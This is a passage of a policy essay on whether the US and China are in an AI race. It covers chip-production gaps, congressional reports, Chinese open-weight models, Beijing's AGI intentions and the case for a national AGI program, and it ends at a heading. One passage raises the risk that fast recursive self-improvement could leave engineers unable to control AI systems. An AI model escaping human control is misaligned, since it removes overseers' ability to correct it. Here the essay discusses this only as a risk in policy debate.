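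The purchasing records are good evidence that Chinese military buyers considered Chinese chips inferior, since they would otherwise have had little reason to seek restricted foreign ones. They are weaker evidence of what the military has, because they show requests to buy chips, not deliveries. A national shortage also does not mean that the military is short. The Commission noted in 2024 that national security work probably needs only a fraction of the computing power that commercial AI does. China could therefore trail far behind the United States in total compute and still have enough for its weapons designers.

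Export controls also may not have caused most of the gap, since China was already well behind in advanced chipmaking when the broad American controls began in 2022. The controls have probably kept the gap wide, but it would exist without them.

The Commission marked ten of its 2026 recommendations as most important, Radio Free Asia reported. Its proposed certificate for chip exporters is based on the assumption that advanced chips are in limited supply, so one country can have more only if the other has less. This is true for chips in a year of shortage, but less true for models, which any number of people can copy at almost no cost.

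### The House committee on chips

In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, the House Select Committee on China made the most detailed case for chips as the measure of success. The committee argued that the United States and its allies still control the chokepoints of AI, the inputs that few suppliers make and China cannot easily replace. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026) presented the investigation as new in November, but the committee's text was ready in April.

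The committee worked mainly from public material: press reports, court cases, export rules, statements by AI companies and two of its own earlier investigations. It also looked at the websites and software of companies that resell access to American models in China. The evidence is broad, but much of it is second-hand, and some of the court cases had led to charges but not convictions.

| How China gets the technology | One of the committee's examples | What the committee wanted |
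|---|---|---|
| Buying chipmaking tools | $38 billion spent with major foreign suppliers in 2024 | MATCH Act: controls on key tools that cover all of China, including servicing |
| Buying permitted chips | More than 400,000 Nvidia H200s that could reach leading Chinese firms | AI OVERWATCH Act: licenses for advanced chips; SCALE Act: limits based on what China can make itself |
| Renting chips abroad | About 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia, reportedly for ByteDance | Remote Access Security Act: power to control cloud access like an export |
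| Ordering through other companies | Nearly three million chip parts that TSMC made for Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei | Fewer exceptions to the rule on checking customers |
| Smuggling | $2.5 billion of servers in a single indictment | Chip Security Act: ways to detect diverted chips; STOP Shells Act: controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms |
| Copying American models | 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as reported by Anthropic | Treating the practice as industrial espionage |

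The committee also wanted higher penalties, more investigators, and personal certification by chief executives that applications for high-risk export licenses are accurate.

Its notes cite estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposed selling Nvidia's newer chips to China. The institute estimates that the United States and its partners can make 35 to 38 times as many advanced logic chips as China, adjusted for quality. Counting only working chips raises the estimate to between 170 and 180 times, because many Chinese chips are faulty.

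That second range is much too precise. The institute estimated that 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend chips work, against 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Combining the lowest and highest of those figures gives an American advantage of about 105 to 600 times. The United States is far ahead in every case, but the estimates are too uncertain to justify basing policy on the difference between 170 and 180.

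Ratios like these can also change quickly when one side starts from almost nothing, so a reader who sees only the ratios might think that side has nearly caught up. An example is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and keeps it from spending much of its time waiting for data. In 2025 the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much of it as China, and the projection for 2026 was 70 times. China would still have enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which together match about 55,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

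The words "and partners" also matter because most of this output comes from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and the key printing machines come from the Netherlands. Washington influences these supplies but does not own them, and its influence is limited. According to the committee's own figures, China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet printing machines, an older type that most Chinese factories could still buy, rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

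China also has some control over American factories. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originates in China, which also holds about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even a 5 percent share matters because a factory has to stop if it lacks one essential material or machine.

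The permitted sales illustrate the difference between being able to cut China off and choosing to do so. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider H200 licenses case by case, and Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, reportedly of 400,000 or more chips. American officials had estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, so the purchases would have been at least twice its annual output. By November, however, Nvidia said that export controls had largely pushed it out of China's AI data centers, and it was ending shipments of the licensed chip family that includes the H200, Newtalk reported. That week Washington also issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centers abroad.

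The committee's evidence does not fully support its claim that China could not have a competitive AI industry without Western supplies. Its examples show that Chinese developers use imported tools, foreign data centers and the outputs of American models, but not what those developers would do if they lost access. With less computing power they might fall years behind, or they might build smaller models that were good enough for most customers. The committee said they were already doing the second, because shortages had pushed companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot toward models that need less computing power.

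### Chinese models in American companies

The joint House report of 20 November 2026 is mainly about the use of Chinese AI models. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), came from its chairman and the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee. They had opened the investigation in April.

Over seven months, the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor. They reviewed the companies' internal tests of Chinese models, received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and met privately with agencies, industry representatives and researchers. Unlike benchmarks, the companies' records can show why a business picked a Chinese model over an American one. The committees had good evidence that use of Chinese models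 was growing, but three technology companies are a small sample and the committees found much of the use hard to track, so they had no reliable figure for its size.

The committees found that companies were choosing Chinese open-weight models for their price, because they performed nearly as well as the leading models, and because companies were free to adapt them. They also found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands". American developers were therefore behind in open-weight models, though their paid models were still the best in the world.

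The foreword's main comparison is with Huawei. In 2012 another House committee warned that the company's network equipment was a threat, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it. The chairmen expected AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that no longer show where it came from.

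The comparison with Huawei is good on traceability but weaker on dependence. Huawei's customers needed it for repairs, spare parts and software updates, whereas a company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer closes or Beijing forbids further releases. Dependence could still grow if companies rely on each new version. The committees reported that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

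The recommendations fall under five headings: build an American alternative, find out which models companies are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying of American models, and set lasting rules with allies. The Record reported that the committees also wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

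Building an American alternative would help the United States whatever a customer's reason for choosing a Chinese model. The race framing tends to obscure a drawback of banning Chinese models. When Anysphere adapts a free Chinese model and sells a coding tool with it, the revenue goes to an American company and American programmers work faster. A ban would reduce China's influence but could also slow the spread of AI through the American economy, at least until a domestic model of similar price and quality appeared. SCSP was arguing that same autumn that the spread of AI was itself the race to win.

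### The gap in late 2026

The Green European Journal reported that, by some estimates, the most capable Chinese models were only three to six months behind the American ones in November 2026, and the gap was closing. It did not say who made the estimates. At the start of that year, Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many benchmarks into one index, had estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

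The latest estimate is much smaller than the one to two years in the Commission's 2024 evidence, but that evidence came from interviews and remarks, so part of the change may come from better measurement. The gap in chip production remained very large over the same period. If chip production alone decided which country had the best models, an advantage of 35 times or more should have produced a lead of more than a few months. The House committee's findings partly explain why it didn't. Chinese developers import chips, rent others abroad, learn from the outputs of American models and design their own models to need less computing power. China's own chip output therefore understates the computing power its developers can use.

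The gap also varies by skill. In September 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests AI models, called a model from the Chinese company Zhipu the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber operations. An American developer reported that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their own example implies a gap of about five months, which is not much shorter. It matters more that anyone can download the Zhipu model.

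These tests are evidence of which country has the best models, but weaker evidence of which will reach AGI first, because outside testers mostly see public models and developers may keep stronger ones to themselves. The public could not use Mythos Preview, for example, when its developer announced it. The tests also don't measure who controls the chip supply or whose AI more hospitals and factories use.

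The chip lead depended partly on decisions Washington had not yet made. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects a policy somewhere in between. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is central to that debate. If it becomes the main source of progress, the country with more computing power could do more of this research and turn its lead in chips into a larger lead in models.

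## Whether China's government is racing to AGI

Jacob Helberg told Reuters in November 2024 that China was racing toward AGI. He could have meant that Chinese companies want to build AGI, that China's government wants to lead the world in AI, or that the government is running a crash effort to reach AGI before anyone else. Knowing which country is ahead does not settle whether he was right, because a country can be close to AGI without trying to get there first, or can try hard and remain years behind.

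These claims need different evidence. A chief executive's speech can show what a company wants, and a national plan can show that a government wants to lead. Evidence of a crash effort would probably include the government putting one body in charge, giving it a large budget, moving scarce chips from ordinary customers to a few laboratories, and restricting what their researchers could publish.

The contest would be the kind of race the Commission had in mind only if the Chinese state were making a crash effort to build AGI. If just some Chinese companies want to build it, American companies with more money are already competing with them. A government can try to lead in AI for decades through factories, exports and chips, without treating AGI as a finish line.

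### The evidence in the 2024 report

The USCC gave plenty of evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo beat China's top Go player, which Chinese commentators describe as a "Sputnik moment". Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into the rest of the economy. The government had also put about $6.2 billion into building data centers in western China, where power and land are cheap, to serve the crowded east. Other investors had added more than $28 billion.

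This is a serious commitment, but mostly to infrastructure and industrial use. The commissioners discussed the number and quality of Chinese companies' AI models, but did not quote any executive who wanted to build AGI.

The military evidence comes from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who examined almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020. They found that 119 of them, about 6 percent, were directly related to AI. Of those 119, 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles, 17 percent for surveillance and reconnaissance, and 16 percent for maintenance and logistics. A navy can want drones that steer themselves, or software that predicts when an engine will fail, without wanting AGI. The sample also leaves out secret contracts and ends two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the commissioners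 themselves called it a "dated snapshot".

Some of the chapter's evidence even suggests that China is not making a crash effort to build AGI. Chinese developers must pass a government security review and prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions to show that a model gives "safe" answers. They must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These rules show that Beijing was willing to slow its companies for political control, but they are only weak evidence against a crash effort because they govern public services more than laboratory research.

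| Claim | What the Commission offered in 2024 | How well it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies want AGI | About 50 companies building AI models, with nothing on their aims | Poorly, though other sources support it |
| The Chinese state wants to lead in AI | The 2017 plan, the AI+ initiative, state money for chips and data centers | Well |
| The Chinese state is running a crash effort to reach AGI first | China's atomic bomb project as a precedent; 119 military AI contracts from 2020 | Hardly at all |

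### Garrison Lovely's criticism and the replies

On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim, because AGI appeared only where the commissioners recommended racing to it. The technology chapter supports his reading, since its long discussion of chips, models, data and military uses does not mention AGI.

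Lovely also listed factual errors, most of which appear in the text. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. ChatGPT launched with a model called GPT-3.5. Lovely said they made this mistake several times, and it appears once in the chapter's account of how ChatGPT surprised Chinese developers. They called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company. They also wrote that generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text", which is garbled, because models generate text from patterns learned from data.

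His complaint that the commissioners confused ChatGPT with its underlying models is fair but less telling. They did call ChatGPT a model, but when they mentioned it alongside GPT-4 in a footnote, they were reporting Baidu's claims about its own product, and many people in the industry used the names just as loosely.

Lovely then looked at the 2017 plan, which set a target of 1 trillion yuan for China's AI industry by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars by his estimate. He cited a commercial forecast that put the 2030 AI market at $155 billion in China and $224 billion in the United States. The comparison is rough because an industry's output is not the same as the size of a country's market. Still, a government that expected AGI by 2030 would hardly have set a target so close to a commercial forecast.

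Some readers who shared Lovely's fear of an arms race also thought his case was weak. One objected that a 2017 plan is almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now, because nearly everyone has changed their mind about AI since then. If Beijing had decided to race, it would probably have done so recently and without announcing it. The same reader thought the slips didn't matter, since people can mix up product names and still be right that AGI matters enormously.

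Lovely replied that he did not rely on the 2017 plan alone, and that the Commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing. The commissioners might have had evidence they couldn't publish, because they receive classified briefings and cannot print what they learn there. But when Kuiken defended the proposal to Axios, he argued that a surprise could come at any time, which would be an odd argument for someone who had seen proof of a Chinese program.

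The objection about private aims is sound, but it also weakens Helberg's own argument. If public documents reveal little about what Chinese leaders want, they cannot show that those leaders are racing. The slips matter less. They suggest that nobody who knew AI well read the final draft, which is a reason to distrust the chapter's technical judgments more than its judgments about China.

### What Chinese companies say

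Better evidence on the companies has appeared since 2024. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), called AGI "a certainty" and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Wu had already made AGI the company's primary objective. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also talks about AGI.

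Some Chinese companies therefore want AGI, although their executives, like American ones, have commercial reasons to talk about it. Such talk attracts investors and researchers, and Alibaba sells the cloud computing that AI developers need. Brookings treats Wu and Liang as exceptions in an industry that mostly cares about cheaper models and wider use.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats these statements as evidence about the government too. Jamestown, a Washington research group, argued in October 2025 that the Chinese leadership now sees general intelligence as both attainable and necessary, and that Beijing is pursuing AGI alongside the spread of AI. This is the most direct published case that the Chinese state wants AGI. Wu runs a private company, however, so his ambitions are weak evidence of the Party's. The claim that Beijing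 is pursuing both aims is more plausible, but a government can follow such a broad industrial strategy without trying to reach AGI before anyone else.

### What Beijing funds

Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, told the House China committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and that AGI is not their goal. As evidence, he cited China's national programs, which focus on applying AI, and the gap in spending between Chinese and American companies. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If the contest came down to computing power and a race to AGI, he said, the United States would have the decisive advantage. Chinese leaders therefore have good reason to compete in some other way.

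Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, called it a puzzle that American and Chinese policymakers differ sharply on AGI when they have similar views of what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space. He does not think China has dropped out of the competition. A few months later, in *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI*, he described AI as "a contest between nations over global power and influence". So the analyst most often quoted against the idea of an AGI race accepts that Beijing wants to lead in AI. Chan also wrote the Brookings article, so it adds detail to his testimony but is not a second opinion.

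Staff at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reached a similar view in *Two Loops*, their March 2026 paper on open-weight models. Its author, Ngor Luong, described China as betting on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" instead of a single breakthrough model. Luong had given the Commission written testimony on Chinese technology funding before she joined the staff.

The two loops in the title are ways that using AI improves it. In the digital loop, a Chinese company gives away a model, thousands of developers adapt it, and other companies build on the improvements. In the physical loop, factories use these models and collect data that improves them. In one Guangdong factory, for example, an AI system inspects products using images from cameras. It has reduced equipment repairs by 20 percent and saves about $140,000 a year. A race to AGI would be unlikely to start with such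 a system, but the same small gain in many thousands of factories would matter a great deal to the Chinese economy.

Luong also pointed out that English translations often render the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") as AGI, although government documents use it for AI that can do many kinds of work, whether or not it matches human intelligence. A city's "AGI plan" may therefore be a plan for flexible factory software. Wu avoided the ambiguity by using the English letters "AGI" in a Chinese sentence.

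The translation point has limits. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes local initiatives that expose AI to real-world problems as a step on China's "march to general AI". If intelligence comes from acting in the physical world, as some researchers believe, putting AI into factories and city services could be a route to AGI as well as an alternative to it. The Beijing institutes that SCSP cited also say openly that they want AGI. Chinese public bodies therefore support some research toward AGI, but on a far smaller scale than a crash program would need.

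Spending suggests the same. Luong cited an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate put China's spending at $98 billion, still less than a third of the four American companies' total. Part of this difference comes from export controls, which prevent Chinese companies from buying certain chips. Luong left open whether China's strategy was "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity".

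If Chinese leaders prefer practical uses of AI, they will probably keep to them even if they get more chips. But if they chose practical uses because they had too few chips to compete for AGI, a larger supply might lead them to start racing.

In April 2025 ChinaTalk presented the arguments as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic (*ChinaTalk's An anon asks the question*). It judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, because there was no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI soon and no central project to build it. The Believer's best argument was that DeepSeek's success had led to high-level meetings and new promises of investment. But much of the excitement over DeepSeek went into adding its model to existing products, from the WeChat messaging app to air conditioners.

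### Chinese policy in 2026

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Robots are also a main focus of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. Under the plan, officials are to coordinate where data centers go. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, local governments had been building data centers to meet targets, often without checking whether there was enough power or demand. Luong reported that data centers in some subsidized western regions were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity.

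The plan's central control over data centers is evidently meant to stop waste, although it would help a government that wanted to concentrate its chips in one AGI project. The plan also encourages ordinary companies to rent computing power from the large cloud providers. A government making a crash effort to build AGI would more likely take computing power away from those companies.

Chan told the committee that China does have something like a Manhattan Project, but for semiconductors. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced chip-printing machine that the United States and its allies keep from China, though commercial use is probably years away. The five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls. Outsiders have noticed this effort even though China has kept parts of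 it secret, which makes it somewhat less likely that they have missed an equally large one for AGI.

The chip program could still be the start of an AGI program, since a government that wanted AGI and lacked chips would have to get chips first. Chinese leaders may not have decided whether to pursue AGI. Making enough of its own chips would help China build phones, cars and weapons whatever its leaders think of AGI, and would let it join a race later.

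China's leading AI companies also share more of their work than they would if the country were in an all-out race. They publish technical papers, and many of their best models are open-weight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that neither the US nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. If Beijing banned its companies from releasing their best models, that would be a warning sign, though it could also be a way to protect sales. The House committees reported that Beijing has considered such a ban for foreign users.

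Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is the strongest public critic of the claim that China is racing. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His article in The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals. It also describes Chinese steps on safety, such as a 2024 proposal for an AI security oversight system and an association that Chinese experts launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

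Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that most of the talk of a race comes from the United States, but China's government could still be racing. Its steps on safety don't rule this out either, since a government that was secretly racing could easily take all of them and would have good reason to.

As of 2026, no public evidence shows that the Chinese state is running a crash effort to build AGI, though some Chinese companies want AGI and the state wants to lead in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of an American race, also treated a Chinese state effort as a possibility when he warned in 2024 of what would follow "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). A hidden program remains possible. Its data centers would be hard to conceal from satellites, but satellite images would not show what the owners hoped to build.

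### The missile gap

Lovely compared the claim that China is racing with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

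The missile gap favored the United States. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union had about four operational missiles, and the United States had dozens.

The two cases involved similar reasoning. Officials and politicians came to treat the figure of 500, an estimate of what Soviet factories could build, as a forecast of what they would build. Kuiken similarly argued from what China might be hiding. In both cases, some of those giving warnings stood to gain. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI and Palantir,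 whose chief executive gave similar warnings, both won large Pentagon contracts. The Transformer article's author has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two should not count as independent critics.

But satellites could settle the dispute over the missile gap by counting launchers, which won't work for the dispute about China because it is mainly about intentions. American officials in 1958 also had better grounds for fear than the Commission had in 2024. The Soviet Union was trying to build long-range missiles, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that its factories were turning them out like sausages, while China's leaders have made no such boast about AGI.

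The missile gap is a less comforting comparison over a longer period, because by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The warnings of 1958 were badly wrong about that decade, but they were right that the Soviet Union could build missiles in large numbers once it decided to. China could likewise be doing little about AGI today and a great deal in 2030. The missile gap also does not show that such fears are usually exaggerated, since the first Soviet atomic bomb came earlier than American intelligence had expected.

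### Whether calling it a race can start one

The Kennedy administration learned in 1961 that the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union did not exist, but still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders then had a real American lead to overcome. They might have built their own missiles anyway, but the American build-up gave them a strong reason to hurry.

Rendall and colleagues fear that something similar could happen with AI. They argue that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. If Congress funded a program to reach AGI first, Chinese leaders could not be sure that it was defensive. If they also believed that AGI might give the United States lasting military superiority, the safe choice would be to start their own program. American officials would then cite the Chinese program as proof that they had been right.

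The best evidence for this comes from chips. China had wanted its own semiconductor industry for decades, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading the world in all major parts of the industry by 2030. To hold China back, the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, and the Biden administration added broad controls in 2022 and 2023. Chan told the House China committee that American restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear".

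However, unlike talk of a race, those restrictions took something away from China. So far, talk alone has not been enough to start a Chinese race to AGI. American officials have talked publicly about an AI race for years, and the Commission called for an AGI program in November 2024, but Beijing did not visibly respond with one of its own. The AI+ policy that the State Council formally adopted in August 2025 is about using AI throughout the economy.

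A real American program might have a greater effect, partly because it would show that Washington took AGI seriously. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project. If Washington spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AGI and its leading researchers stopped publishing, Chinese leaders who had thought AGI was mostly Silicon Valley hype might well change their minds.

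An American program could also speed China up more directly. Lawfare published an argument that AI knowledge leaks so easily through copying and reverse engineering that racing ahead often helps competitors advance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the winner-takes-all view raises the risk of conflict between the two countries, possibly over Taiwan. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* adds that this view makes cooperation with China unacceptable to many in the American government and AI industry, even though Chinese leaders may be open to sharing what they learn.

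Ignoring China would still be unwise. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks that a strategy based on an incomplete picture of it could do more harm than the threat itself. The United States can protect its laboratories from theft and gather better intelligence on Chinese AI without announcing a race, and both would be useful whether or not Beijing is racing. A national program to reach AGI first, by contrast, makes the most sense if China is already racing, and it is also the American policy most likely to make China start racing if it isn't.

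## Whether losing the race is the greater danger

A national AGI program could provoke a Chinese one and still be worth having, if losing to China would be bad enough. The Commission and SCSP both seem to have reasoned this way, but neither set out the argument in full. It needs roughly five premises:

1. AGI is near enough that the government should plan for it now.
2. The first country to have AGI gains a lasting advantage.
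3. China would get there first if the United States did not hurry.
4. A Chinese win would be worse than the extra risk that comes from hurrying.
5. A state program would speed up the United States more than it provoked China to speed up.

| Premise | The Commission and its members | SCSP | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is near | No date; Kuiken warned of a surprise at any moment | "expected to be here this year" (2025) | Assumed by the Commission; SCSP cited two sources, one by its own president |
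| 2. Lasting advantage | A leader in key technologies will "tip the balance of power" | "dominance for the next century" | Asserted, without saying how AGI would do it |
| 3. China would win | "China is racing towards AGI" (Helberg) | China is "more organized to pursue AGI" | Argued, mostly from evidence about AI in general |
| 4. A Chinese win is worse | Kuiken would take "American democracy" | "free versus authoritarian nations" | Preference for an American win stated; comparison with the risks of haste assumed |
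| 5. More speed than it provokes | Nothing | Several programs at once, "maximizing the chances of success" | Assumed |

On the fourth premise, both bodies gave a reason to prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, but that reason does not settle how much danger is worth accepting to get one. SCSP's memo does not discuss the risks of haste, or whether several American crash programs would lead China to speed up its own work.

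### Whether AGI is near enough to plan for

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since shortened quickly, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects even earlier dates from the heads of leading developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought human-level AI was probably three to five years away. Both men run companies that sell AI, but they also see new systems before the public does.

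However, a government can plan for AGI without racing to build it, and a race only makes sense if AGI is far enough away for a new program to contribute and close enough for a head start to matter. If AGI arrived in 2027, a program that Congress funded in 2025 would probably still be building its data centers, unless the government took over private ones. Starting a year earlier would hardly matter if AGI arrived in 2047. SCSP forecast that the next level of AGI would come in 2025, which would have left its proposed programs no time to build anything.

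### What the first country would gain

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement of the second premise: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the strongest version of this idea, the winner gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". Second place would be a disaster in that case, but not in a weaker version, where the first country would get richer and better armed for some years.

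*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety, gives the best account of how a country could get such an advantage. It describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next AI systems. Each generation would be better at research than the one before, so a small lead could quickly become a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that an American developer automates its research six months before any Chinese developer, and that automated research is ten times as fast. By the time a Chinese developer automates its own research, the American one will have done the equivalent of five more years of work.

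A country with that kind of lead might design missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons that no rival could match. It might even learn to find and destroy a rival's missiles and submarines, and so no longer fear nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja give this answer to critics who point out that China and the United States are only months apart. Amodei similarly wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

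*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two further conditions for AI to put other countries at America's mercy. The jump in military power would have to be sudden, because other countries would see a gradual one coming and could catch up or interfere. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities is not at America's mercy.

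Those conditions are demanding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step forward in AI would be enough. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but probably not one a level or two behind. To get 15 levels ahead, the leader would have to keep its rivals from copying its work, which AI companies cannot reliably do. On a five-point security scale, where a five would stop a determined effort by a powerful government, experts generally rate the companies at two or three. A rival can also train its own model on the answers the leader's model gives to customers.

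Better weapons also take time to build. A superhuman engineer might design a new drone in an afternoon, but factories would still need months or years to make a hundred thousand of them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. His paper is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, commissioned with RAND, a policy research organization.

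The American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 is a useful test of the premise. During those years the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and Mao Zedong's Communists won most of China. The monopoly helped the United States, but it was brief and did not bring world domination. A supporter of racing can reply that AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, might design a better version of itself. That difference is real, so the second premise depends heavily on whether automated research accelerates as much as Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

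But even rapid acceleration may not leave the first country with an advantage. Engineers would have less time to understand each new system, so they would be more likely to lose control of one, and a government cannot use an AI it has lost control of to dominate anyone.

Some critics think the claimed advantages of reaching AGI first are too vague to test. The Cairo Review calls them "unspecified". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to get far enough ahead, because that would take a breakthrough the other could not copy. A lasting first-mover advantage is still possible, but the Commission and SCSP treated it as the normal result of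 coming first.

### Whether China would win without an American program

The third premise is about what would happen if the United States did not hurry. Even without a state program, American companies would be building AI as fast as they could. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The Commission therefore needed to show that China would overtake these companies unless the government joined in, which is much harder than showing that China is a serious competitor.

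The best argument that losing the race is the greater danger is that American models are only months ahead, and China could erase that lead by stealing a model at the right moment. If AI systems then began to improve themselves recursively, a few months could decide the race. This is a good argument for guarding American models closely, but a weaker one for a crash program, because such a program would produce more models worth stealing.

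Recursive self-improvement would also tend to favor the United States and its allies, because they have far more chips for automated researchers to use. The best argument that the winner would gain a lasting advantage is therefore also a reason to expect American companies to gain it without a national program.

No one has produced public evidence that China's government is making a crash effort to build AGI. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers Chinese AI a serious threat but wants officials to stop thinking in terms of a race. In CNAS's *China's AI Rise* (2026), he argues that they should measure how dangerous Chinese systems are in absolute terms. An AI that helps criminals attack hospitals is dangerous even if an American model could do it better.

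### Whether a Chinese win would be worse than the risks of haste

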